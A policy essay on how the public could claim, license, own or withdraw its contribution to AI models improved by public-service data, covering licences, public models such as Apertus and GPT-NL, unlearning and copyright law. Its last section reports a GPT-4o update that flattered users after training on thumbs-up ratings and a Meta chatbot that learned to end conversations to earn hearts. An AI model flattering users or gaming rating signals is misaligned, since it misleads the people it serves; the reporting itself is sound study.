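Trustees would bargain for the people whose data they hold. But what one city's residents teach a benefits chatbot could help people in every other city, including places without a trust. A fifth answer is therefore to give the public at large a claim on the improved model, whoever built it, because a population should benefit from what it teaches a model.

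The argument starts from the fact that taxes pay for both the chatbot and the caseworkers whose corrections improve it. If the vendor sells the improved model to 300 other towns at full price, taxpayers pay again for improvements that public services helped to make. The developer can fairly reply that most of the model's ability came from the developer's own training, so the public has a claim to the improvement but not to the whole model. When learning is pooled across services, there is no separate improvement to hand over, so the public's return has to take another form, such as cheaper access.

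Governments could secure public control through a public-interest licence, which would attach conditions to the data or money they provide and leave the model with the company that built it. Or public institutions could build and run models themselves.

### The limits of plain openness

The simplest licence would let anyone use the city's corrected answers for any purpose. In *noodl: An experiment in equitable data licensing*, Tarkowski (2026) argues that such licences favour the strongest users. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company can download the same language dataset on the same terms, but only the company has the computers, money and staff to turn it into a product quickly. That product can fill the local market before local developers finish theirs. Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licences, has heard similar complaints in discussions about African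 language data.

Some advocates of openness object that restrictions close off a shared resource. They have a point, because users need time and legal advice to comply with every condition. A small town would gain more from a free file of corrected answers than from one it needed a lawyer to use. Conditions make most sense if they apply to the companies that can afford to comply.

### Five conditions

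The city could license its corrected conversations on the condition that the vendor returns improvements, such as the adapter it trained or the examples it filtered. It could also demand free access for public bodies, or a capped price. Suppose the vendor spends $20,000 a year running the chatbot for one town and charges $60,000. A cap at running cost plus 20% would cut the price to $24,000, but the vendor would have little reason to keep improving the product, so the cap should also cover development costs.

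Share-alike terms require anyone who builds on the licensed material to release the result under the same licence. This duty usually begins when somebody distributes the result, so it usually doesn't bind a vendor that only runs a model on its own servers. Free-software developers had the same problem with companies that ran open software as an online service and, as Tarkowski recounts, responded with the Affero General Public License, which covers that case. A share-alike licence for deployment data would likewise have to apply as soon as a vendor offers a service that runs on a model trained with the data.

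The city might also limit how others use the improved model, for instance by barring them from using it to guess which claimants are lying. It would need a right to audit, because otherwise it would have to take the vendor's word for which data went into a model and how much the model costs to run.

### Existing licences and government rights

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wrote the *Kaitiakitanga License* for its own language tools and data. The licence is named after the Māori word for guardianship, and Te Hiku Media remains the guardian of the material when other people use it. The broadcaster worries that most Māori lack the resources to benefit from open data, so simply opening its data would let outsiders colonise them "digitally in the modern world". Tarkowski credits the licence with establishing the principle that benefits should flow back to the community. Te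 Hiku Media calls it a living licence and expects to keep changing it. Changing terms may suit a community that trusts its guardian, but a company about to spend millions on training would want to know which version binds it.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed for African language data, varies its terms by the user's country. All users must credit the source and share what they make from the data on the same terms. Before using the data, users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also provide a benefit chosen by the dataset's provider, such as money, access to computers or training for local staff.

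By April 2026, NOODL covered only one dataset, of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. The dataset's creators chose the licence in workshops. Tarkowski questions whether a small community could enforce it, since somebody has to monitor how companies use the data. The extra duties also don't apply to companies in China, because the World Bank does not class China as high-income. A version for public services could avoid that problem by basing its terms on the type of user instead of the country, with free use for councils, schools and hospitals and a fee for vendors.

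Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), first proposed in 2018, limit what people may do with a model. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, bars using the model for medical advice or for fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Anyone who passes the model on must also pass on these limits. Such licences can protect people from harmful uses, but they don't require users to give anything back. A ban broad enough to cover all medical advice could also stop a hospital from using a model that its own patients had helped to improve.

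Governments have older ways of keeping a stake in what they fund. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities and companies can own the inventions they make with federal research money. The funding agency keeps a free licence for government use and "march-in" rights, which let it force the owner to license the invention to somebody else on reasonable terms. The agency can use march-in rights if the owner fails to bring the invention into practical use, meet health or safety needs, satisfy federal requirements for public use, or keep a promise to manufacture in the United States. No agency used this power in the law's first forty years, despite several petitions over drug prices. The Act covers inventions that could be patented, and model weights probably could not be. It also applies to inventions made with federal research funding, which does not include a city's subscription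 to a chatbot.

Government-purpose rights, which come from US defence contracts, offer a better template. When a contractor develops software with both its own money and the government's, the Defense Department can use and change the software and let other contractors do so, but only for government purposes. This limit ends after five years unless the parties agree on a different period. Until then, the contractor has exclusive commercial rights to the software.

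A similar split would suit a model that a city and a vendor improved together. Any public body could use the improvements, and the vendor could sell them to everyone else. But the defence rule does not apply to ordinary commercial products, and it counts only money as a contribution. Lawmakers would have to extend it to count residents' data and caseworkers' corrections too.

| Text | What triggers the condition | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
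|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga Licence | Use of Te Hiku Media's tools or data | Respect for its guardianship, with benefits flowing back to the community | Te Hiku Media |
| NOODL | Use of the dataset, with extra duties in high-income countries | Credit and share-alike from everyone; an agreed benefit from users in high-income countries | The dataset's provider |
| RAIL | Using the model or passing it on | No prohibited uses, and the same limits for the next user | Whoever issued the licence |
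| March-in rights | One of four failures by the owner of a federally funded invention | A licence for another company on reasonable terms | The funding agency |
| Government-purpose rights | Joint funding of non-commercial software under a defence contract | Government use, including through other contractors | The Defense Department |

A resident whose questions improved a model could not normally enforce these conditions. She would depend on an institution to enforce them, and it might have other priorities, as the history of march-in rights suggests. A contract could at least name other public bodies as beneficiaries and let them sue, which English law has allowed since 1999.

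### Can a licence bind a model?

A licence usually permits something that the law would otherwise forbid. Copyright forbids unauthorised copying of books and software, but it may not cover model weights, because it protects people's creative choices and a training program computes weights automatically. If no property right covers the weights, their licence is only a contract, which binds a company that accepted it but probably not a stranger who finds a copy online.

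Copyright in the training data has gaps too. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a two-part legal commentary, explains that EU law lets companies train on works they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has opted out. A resident's one-line question may also be too short for copyright to protect.

The city has more power over its chat logs because they are private. It can refuse to release them until the vendor signs a contract or, if the vendor already hosts the chatbot, forbid training on them until the two agree on terms. The contract can require the vendor to impose the same terms on anyone it supplies. This control weakens once somebody publishes the data or the model, so public-interest conditions are easiest to enforce on unpublished material.

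A law could avoid these difficulties. Wolters Kluwer proposes a levy on the revenue from all commercial use of models trained on publicly available information. Rightholders could no longer refuse to let developers train on their work, but they would receive money even from companies that would never have agreed to a licence. Some of the money could go to cultural institutions and public AI infrastructure. A similar levy could apply to deployment data, though vendors might raise their prices to councils to cover it. It would also provide only money, and no say over how the model behaves.

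### Three public models

A public institution that owns its model doesn't have to monitor a vendor, but it does have to pay for the training. In September 2025, researchers at the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights and training code are public and whose data is documented. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the funding for Apertus and related research includes more than 10 million hours of processor time on the Alps supercomputer. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that time would cost over $20 million.

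The research team decides when to update Apertus. Martin Jaggi, one of its leaders, told ti&m, a Swiss IT company, that the team planned two releases a year, including a completely new base model towards the end of 2026. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that by September version 2.0 had moved to 2027 on the roadmap. A canton that runs its own copy can keep the old version for as long as it likes.

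The Dutch project GPT-NL has a public budget of €13.5 million and a team of about 25 people. TNO, a research organisation, is building it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, an IT cooperative for education and research. According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026), one pilot is testing whether GPT-NL would improve Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 municipalities use and that handled almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. The forensic institute is fine-tuning the model to classify evidence. The Dutch national library, KB, is also trying out the model and expects a public version at the end of the year (KB, 2026).

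AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapts existing models to Southeast Asian languages in a project called SEA-LION. The Singapore government announced S$70 million for the wider language-model programme in 2023. AI Singapore built one version of SEA-LION on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model and how its developers trained it. A small state can thus build on another state's work, and it will soon have more models to choose from. On December 4, 2026, the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B with its weights, training code, logs and much of its data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026).

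| | Apertus | GPT-NL | SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Over 10 million processor hours, plus funds from the ETH Board | €13.5 million | S$70 million for the wider programme |
| Openness | Public weights and code, documented data | Public code; weights on request under a controlled licence | Public weights; other terms depend on the base model |
| Who decides on updates | The research team | TNO and its partners; data providers have a voice | AI Singapore |
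| Learning from deployment | Voluntary feedback since September 2026 | Local fine-tuning in a pilot | Mainly adaptation with regional-language data |

Of the three, only Apertus appears to have an arrangement for learning from ordinary users. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its chatbot, Lumo. According to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), users can choose to send anonymised feedback on the answers, and Proton can share this feedback with the research team. Imanol Schlag, another leader of the project, called such feedback "the one ingredient that open models have been missing".

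If the Apertus team publishes the next version on the same terms, everyone will get a model that has learned from Lumo's users. This comes close to the ideal, although those users are a private company's customers rather than users of a public service. But Apertus's permissive licence, Apache 2.0, does not require companies to share their improvements. A vendor could train Apertus further on a city's logs and sell the result without sharing anything back. A government that wanted improvements to be shared would need to combine public ownership with licence conditions that require it.

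### How far public models trail

The digital agency Liip runs a chatbot that answers questions using the City of Zurich's official web pages, with one version on Apertus and another on a commercial model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports an August test that gave each model the same 20 questions and scored the answers from 1 to 6. Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70, against 5.15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna scored higher on six questions, Apertus on two, and they tied on twelve. When asked for the mayor's name, Luna gave it correctly, but Apertus replied that its documents did not contain it.

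The gap was wider in real use, where Liip's software rated 87% of Luna's answers as good, compared with 59% of Apertus's. Users did not ask both versions the same questions, so these figures are less comparable. Apertus cost about four times as much per token, so Liip gave it half as much text from the city's pages. The Apertus version also used a different search model, so some of the errors came from the surrounding software. But Luna is the smallest model in its family, and OpenAI has more capable ones.

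Estimates of the overall gap vary. Jaggi puts fully open models a few months behind those that publish only their weights, and those a few months behind the best commercial models. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. A city may not need the best model, but it needs one that sticks to its official pages. Liip considered this its most important test, and Apertus did poorly on it. Still, the canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents, a task that suits a model strong in Switzerland's languages.

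GPT-NL had weaker early results. Its developers train only on material they have positive permission to use, which excludes Wikipedia and most of the open web. Wolters Kluwer compares GPT-NL's benchmark results from late 2025 with those of a small version of Apertus, which scored higher on all four Dutch tests. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL scored barely better than guessing. The figures are provisional because the developers had not yet trained GPT-NL to follow instructions, and the two models differ in other ways. But the results suggest that strict permission rules can make a model much worse.

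Weak performance could also reduce what contributors get back. The publishers whose archives trained GPT-NL will share 50% of its licence revenue but receive no payment up front, so they will earn little if few organisations buy a licence.

### Publishing the weights

Developers can't recall model weights once other people have downloaded them. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, points out that models like Apertus can help both criminals and the people defending against them. Jaggi, whose team develops Apertus, accepts that they can't fully track how people use it. GPT-NL's developers chose a controlled licence partly for this reason. Under the licence, they know who has the weights and can notify users of changes, such as a withdrawal of data, according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*. They can't retrain the model every time a provider withdraws data, so they keep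 paying departing providers until the next version comes out.

Publishing a model trained on patient records would be especially risky, because the model may reproduce parts of them. But a health service can own a model without offering it for download. It could publish the base model, keep the adapter trained on patients' notes on its own secure machines, and let other public hospitals use it there. It could also publish test questions and invented examples that teach the same lessons. Outside researchers would then have less to inspect, so the health service would need independent auditors with access to what it keeps private.

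The United Nations uses the term "digital public good" for open technology that respects privacy, does no harm by design and helps meet the UN's development goals. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) find that very few AI systems meet the formal standard. The rector of the United Nations University writes in a foreword that none has received formal recognition. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues conclude that a licence can't guarantee that a model does no harm, because fine-tuning and new uses keep changing it after release. They recommend continued testing, clear responsibility for each part of the system and a way for people to seek redress. These duties matter even more for a model that keeps learning from its users.

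### The state as owner

A state could misuse a model it owned. A ministry trying to save money could train a benefits chatbot to discourage claims, or search residents' questions for signs of fraud. GPT-NL's pilots include a municipal assistant and work on criminal evidence. The two uses are separate, but residents would have good reason to want a legal barrier between them before either is used to improve a shared model.

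Governments can also use powers meant to protect the public to pressure their opponents. In August 2025, during a wider dispute between the US government and Harvard, the Commerce Department told the university that it was starting the march-in process over Harvard's patents. A ministry with the power to revoke a model licence could threaten a university or newspaper that criticised the government in the same way.

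Published weights give some protection here because nobody can recall them. If a ministry changed the chatbot's answers for political reasons, a council or newspaper could run the old version and show the difference. A government could also give control of the model to an independent body, as many countries do with public broadcasting. GPT-NL already has a Content Board that gives publishers and other data providers a say in the model's future. If GPT-NL began to learn from Gem users' conversations, those users would have a similar claim to seats on the board.

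## Can the public's contribution be separated from the model and withdrawn?

Four of the five proposals depend on whether someone can identify the public's contribution inside a trained model. A city that owns an improvement needs to be able to take it away when the contract ends. A resident who withdraws her consent may want the model to lose what it learned from her. Trustees who release data for a year want the resulting improvement to end when the year does, and a licence fee based on contributions requires someone to measure them. Only vendor control doesn't require this, so if nobody can separate the public's contribution from the rest of the model, control falls by default to the company that holds the model.

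How far anyone can separate it depends mostly on choices that engineers make before training starts.

### Keeping the contribution in an adapter

A contribution is easiest to separate if nobody mixes it into the base model in the first place. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, works this way. It leaves a grid of base weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product is the change:

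new weights = W + BA

In the city's adapter, A has 16 rows, and A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model's outputs are at first identical to the base model's. Training changes only A and B, so removing them restores the base model.

An adapter's small size limits what it can learn, because every row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows in A. A few thousand corrected answers usually fit within that limit, but a new language might not.

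The separation lasts only as long as the vendor maintains it. If the vendor trains one adapter on ten cities' corrections, no city can remove its own part. If the vendor adds BA to W and keeps only the sum, the adapter is no longer stored separately, although anyone who still has W can subtract it from the sum to recover the change. The vendor might also use the adapted model's answers to train its shared model. The shared model would then retain what it learned from the city even after the city deleted its adapter, so a contract that gives the city its adapter should also forbid this training.

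Even a perfectly separate adapter works only with its own base model. It keeps the city's contribution apart from the vendor's but mixes residents' contributions together, because training on each conversation adjusts many of the same 131,072 numbers. Paying a single resident for their contribution, or removing it, therefore requires other methods.

### Measuring who contributed what

The obvious way to measure a contribution is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes this as the rigorous check on any faster method, but one that takes too much computation to repeat for large language models. Retraining can also give contributors too little credit.

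Suppose three cities train a shared adapter. Northtown and Easttown supply the same corrections about tenancy agreements, which raise the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points whether the model is trained on one copy or both. Westtown's corrections about disability benefits add another 3 points. If only Northtown or only Easttown leaves, the model loses nothing, because the other city's identical corrections remain. If each city were paid according to what the model would lose if that city left, only Westtown would be paid.

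The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids this. It considers every order in which the cities could join and averages what each city adds when it joins. Northtown adds 6 points when it joins before Easttown, which happens in half of the orders, and nothing when it joins after, so its average is 3.

| City | Points lost if only this city leaves | Shapley value |
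|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 0 | 3 |
| Easttown | 0 | 3 |
| Westtown | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 9 |

The Shapley values are attractive for dividing a licence fee because they add up to the whole gain, but contributors can exploit them. If Northtown registered two departments that each supplied the same corrections, three contributors would share the 6 points, and Northtown would receive 4 of them instead of 3. The values also depend on the choice of test, and Westtown would earn nothing if the test contained no questions about disability benefits.

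Computing exact Shapley values means training a model on every combination of contributors' data. That takes seven training runs for three cities and more than a million for twenty. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a paper on tracing bad answers back to training data, describes this retraining as infeasible for even moderately sized models. A newer method, In-Run Data Shapley, estimates the values during a single training run.

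Influence functions also avoid retraining. They estimate how much worse the model would do on a test question if one training example had been missing:

increase in error ≈ (1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Here n is the number of training examples. Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on one item changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change. Roughly, an example gets credit if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also helps with the test question. H has an entry for every pair of weights, about 17 billion even for the small adapter above, so researchers have to approximate it.

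The approximations have a mixed record. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom wrote that existing estimates often matched the results of actual retraining only weakly. Their method, MAGIC, came close to those results by tracing the calculations back through the whole training run, but only someone with access to that run, usually the vendor, can use it.

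Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists pricing and auditing among the uses of attribution. If a vendor owed residents a share of its revenue based on attribution, it could pick the method that paid them the least.

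Cities could avoid most of this by measuring only the total gain, comparing results with the adapter on and off, and agreeing in advance how to divide it. For example, each city's share of the money could be proportional to the number of its corrections that passed an agreed quality check. This would overpay some cities and underpay others, but they could all check the calculation.

### Exact withdrawal and its cost

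A withdrawal is exact only if the resulting model could have come from training without the person's data. The vendor can always achieve this by going back to a version from before it used her data and retraining on everyone else's. With a large shared model, the vendor would have to repeat an expensive training run to carry out one person's withdrawal.

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to remove a person's data that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer divides the training data into separate groups called shards, trains one model on each shard, and combines the models' answers. When somebody withdraws, the developer retrains only the model for the shard that held their data.

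The saving shrinks as more people withdraw. With S shards of equal size, a random withdrawal misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S. If k people withdraw, they all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^k, so the average number of shards to retrain is:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With 20 shards and 20 withdrawals, an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 13, shards need retraining. This takes about 64% as much computation as training all 20.

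| Withdrawals handled together | Average number of shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of full training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Withdrawals from a popular service could exceed these numbers. Over four months in 2026, 60,000 patients joined England's national opt-out, or about 500 a day. At that rate, the developer would have to retrain every shard every day.

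With 200 shards, handling 20 withdrawals would take about 10% of the computation of full training. But if the city had 20,000 corrected conversations, each model would learn from 100 of them instead of 1,000, and would probably learn less. Grouping people who are likely to leave together works better than adding shards. If each city has its own shard, only that shard's model needs retraining when the city leaves.

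Combining the models' answers is another problem. The developer can use a vote to combine twenty models' answers on whether a student qualifies for a rent supplement, but cannot easily do the same for the wording of a letter. Adapters reduce the computing resources that sharding needs, since the developer can train one per shard and run them all on the same base model. The developer can then retrain an adapter without a particular resident's data, but this does not remove anything the base model had already learned about her from other sources.

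Testing may be the main cost of withdrawing residents' contributions from a single city's adapter. Suppose a training run costs $300 and testing the new version costs $4,000. If 200 residents withdrew over a year, retraining and testing after each request would cost $860,000, while doing so once a month would cost $51,600. Residents would wait up to a month, which seems reasonable to make withdrawal affordable.

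Exact withdrawal also conflicts with another protection, deleting logs early. To retrain the model without one resident's conversation, the city has to keep everyone else's. If it deletes all conversations after 30 days, it can later remove a whole adapter but can't remove one person's influence on it. One solution is to give every adapter an expiry date and train its replacement only on recent conversations from people who still agree to their use.

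### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. A typical method trains the model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text, while training it on other examples to preserve its general ability. This takes far less computation than retraining, but the developer has to show that it worked.

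*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 benchmark called MUSE, which tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced the model's ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it, but only one prevented a test from revealing whether particular text had been in the training data. The methods also often damaged the model's general ability and worked poorly when removal requests were repeated, which a public service would have to expect.

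Ordinary changes to a model can undo unlearning. In a 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability. The models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. This rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run. A city could therefore approve a model after unlearning, only for the unwanted knowledge to return when the model's host compresses the weights.

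Two papers cited in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) report problems with the tests used to evaluate unlearning. Thaker and colleagues found that small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks exposed information that the model had supposedly unlearned, or damage that the original tests had missed. Feng and colleagues found that some tests taught the model new information while checking what it remembered, which could make successful unlearning look like failure. Researchers therefore cannot be sure how well many unlearning methods work.

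Deciding what to remove from a model is also difficult when several people taught it the same thing. *DUSK*, a benchmark published in 2026, tests this with sets of documents that share some facts and differ in others. Most of the nine methods it tested could remove the wording of the unwanted documents, but they often failed to remove the facts found only in those documents without damaging what the model had learned of the shared facts. A resident's withdrawal should remove the details of her illness, but the chatbot should still tell people that working students qualify for rent support if it also learned that rule from other conversations.

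The Business Software Alliance's claim that unlearning is not technically feasible is too broad, because a vendor can delete an adapter or retrain it without one person's data. The claim is nearly true for a large pooled model, because exact retraining is rarely affordable and a vendor cannot yet reliably prove that a cheaper method worked.

### What models memorise

Models keep some of their training data almost word for word. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a passage as memorised if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. This definition leaves out most learning. For example, a model that has learned to write politely from thousands of letters may not contain any of them.

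Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model with six billion weights had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Models memorised more when they were larger or saw the same text repeatedly. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some famous books almost entirely, but that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books.

These studies measured memorisation of general text, so they can't show how much of a hospital's or council's data a model would memorise. Memorisation remains untested even for Foresight, a model trained on NHS records. But the studies suggest some precautions. A city can remove duplicates and names before training, and avoid training repeatedly on the same small set of conversations. These measures make withdrawal less urgent because the model will contain fewer private details.

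### When weights count as personal data

The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to consider whether a trained model contains personal data. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models are not always anonymous, because personal information can remain "absorbed" in the weights even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could obtain personal data about the people in its training set, from the weights or by asking the model questions, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain that data.

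A regulator may reach different conclusions about two copies of the same model, demanding more testing of one that anyone can download than of one that only a hospital's employees can use. A city that published its fine-tuned weights would therefore find it harder to show that they were anonymous.

The Hamburg data protection commissioner had taken a different view in July 2024, arguing that language models do not store personal data. The EDPB's opinion leaves room for regulators to keep disagreeing. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and expects regulators to reach different conclusions.

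Whether a model still contains personal data affects who has to answer for a vendor's unlawful training. If it does, a council acting as a separate controller should make an appropriate check on how the vendor developed the model before deploying it. If the vendor has made the model truly anonymous, and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation. The vendor's earlier breach should not make later use of the model unlawful, although the GDPR still covers any new personal data that residents type in.

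Data protection law gives residents less control over a model as the vendor gets better at removing their personal details from it. A resident may have a claim while the model can reveal her illness, but once it can't, she has no data protection claim to the more general skill it gained from her conversation, even if the vendor earns money from that skill.

### When weights count as a copy

Copyright courts have disagreed about whether a model contains the works it learned from. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that memorising the lyrics in a model was itself copying (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The court held that storing them as probabilities made no difference. It also held that the EU exception for text and data mining, the automated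 analysis of large collections, covered preparing the training data but not training the model. Hogan Lovells reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge found that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store one, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The two rulings treat weights very differently, though they do not conflict on every point because the works and the laws were different.

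Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. A High Court judge said the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing the following year. Taylor Wessing expects that a ruling for Getty would apply to the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion but presumably not to the online version, whose weights stay on servers abroad. A public body that ran its own copy to avoid depending on a vendor could then face a copyright risk that users of a hosted service avoid.

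The EU's Court of Justice received its first generative AI case from Hungary, where the web publisher Like Company sued Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court in November to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the company's articles. He still addressed them, and according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the text and data mining exception generally allows training on protected works. This view is more favourable to developers than the Munich ruling. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to decide.

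Szpunar also thinks a chatbot's provider may infringe publishers' rights when the chatbot retrieves an article and recognisably repeats its wording, but those rights do not cover the facts the article reports. The same limit would apply to the caseworker who taught the benefits chatbot that working students qualify for rent support. Copyright might protect a carefully written explanation of the rule, but it would not let anyone own the rule or withdraw it from a model.

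American courts have not decided whether a model is a copy, although more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue that judges applying current law will most likely find that a model contains a work only if someone can extract it without much difficulty, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the earlier cases.) The test they predict, like the EDPB's, depends on what someone can get out of the model. Neither test would give the public a claim to a general improvement in how the model answers.

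### Orders to delete models

A regulator does not have to separate a contribution if it can order the company to destroy the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this several times. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, required the company to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company was already bankrupt, so the order mattered mainly as a precedent.

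In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A year later, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the FTC ordered Edmodo, an online platform for schools, to delete models developed with children's data that neither parents nor schools had properly authorised. That December, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order over its use of facial recognition, and had to tell other companies that held the images to delete them and anything they had built with them. In 2024, the security company Avast agreed to delete algorithms derived from customers' browsing records.

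These orders are a strong deterrent, because a company can lose its investment in a model as well as pay a fine. But they followed alleged deception or other unlawful conduct, and a resident cannot demand one just because she has changed her mind. The products involved were also more specialised than a general language model that hundreds of public bodies use. A regulator might hesitate to switch off a benefits chatbot in 300 towns because the vendor had misused one town's records.

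European data protection authorities can also order a company to erase a model. The EDPB requires their measures to be proportionate, so deletion is easier to justify for a small adapter than for a large shared model. A contract clause that requires deletion, such as GSA's, goes further in one respect, because the public body does not have to prove that the vendor did anything wrong.

### What control remains

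| Form of control | City's separate adapter | City's copy with all weights changed | Vendor's pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the improvement | Possible, but it works only with the base model | Possible by contract, if the base model's licence allows it | No separate improvement to own; the city can negotiate a price or access |
| Withdrawing the whole city | Remove the adapter | Delete the copy and return to the base model | Stop future training; removing past learning needs retraining |
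| Withdrawing one resident | Retrain the adapter without her, preferably in batches | Retrain the copy from the base model | Usually only from future versions |
| Ending a trust's permission | Switch off the adapter | Stop using the copy | Limits on later use, if the vendor agreed to them |
| Paying for contributions | Compare results with the adapter on and off | Compare the copy with the base model | An agreed formula or levy |

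Under the first two arrangements, the city also has to prevent the vendor from using the city's conversations or the adapted model's answers elsewhere. With a pooled model, the city has to negotiate before it releases any data, because afterwards it can only threaten to withhold new data.

Small towns can pool their data and still keep the right to leave. Several towns could train a shared adapter and replace it every year with one trained from the unchanged base model, using data only from towns and residents who still agree. A town that left would have to wait for the next version, but the vendor could then delete the old adapter along with what the model had learned from that town.

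## Who decides how the improved model behaves?

Towns that train a shared adapter have to agree on what counts as a good answer. If they train it on caseworkers' corrections, it will learn to answer like a caseworker, whereas training it on residents' ratings will move it towards what residents like to hear. Whoever picks the training signal makes an alignment choice, even if they think of it as learning from the public.

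### The flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the damage. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

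The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its account, OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

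The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and users in a small live trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it relied on the users' reactions. The trial also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same kind of signal it had used in training, and a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the trial results are good.

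### What models learn from ratings

Meta ran into a milder problem when it trained its chatbot to get heart emojis from users. Han and colleagues found that the version trained with the most emphasis on hearts used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% for the baseline, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. People often give a heart as they leave, so the model had learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In a benefits office, someone may get the wrong answer if the chatbot doesn't ask a follow-up question about part-time work.

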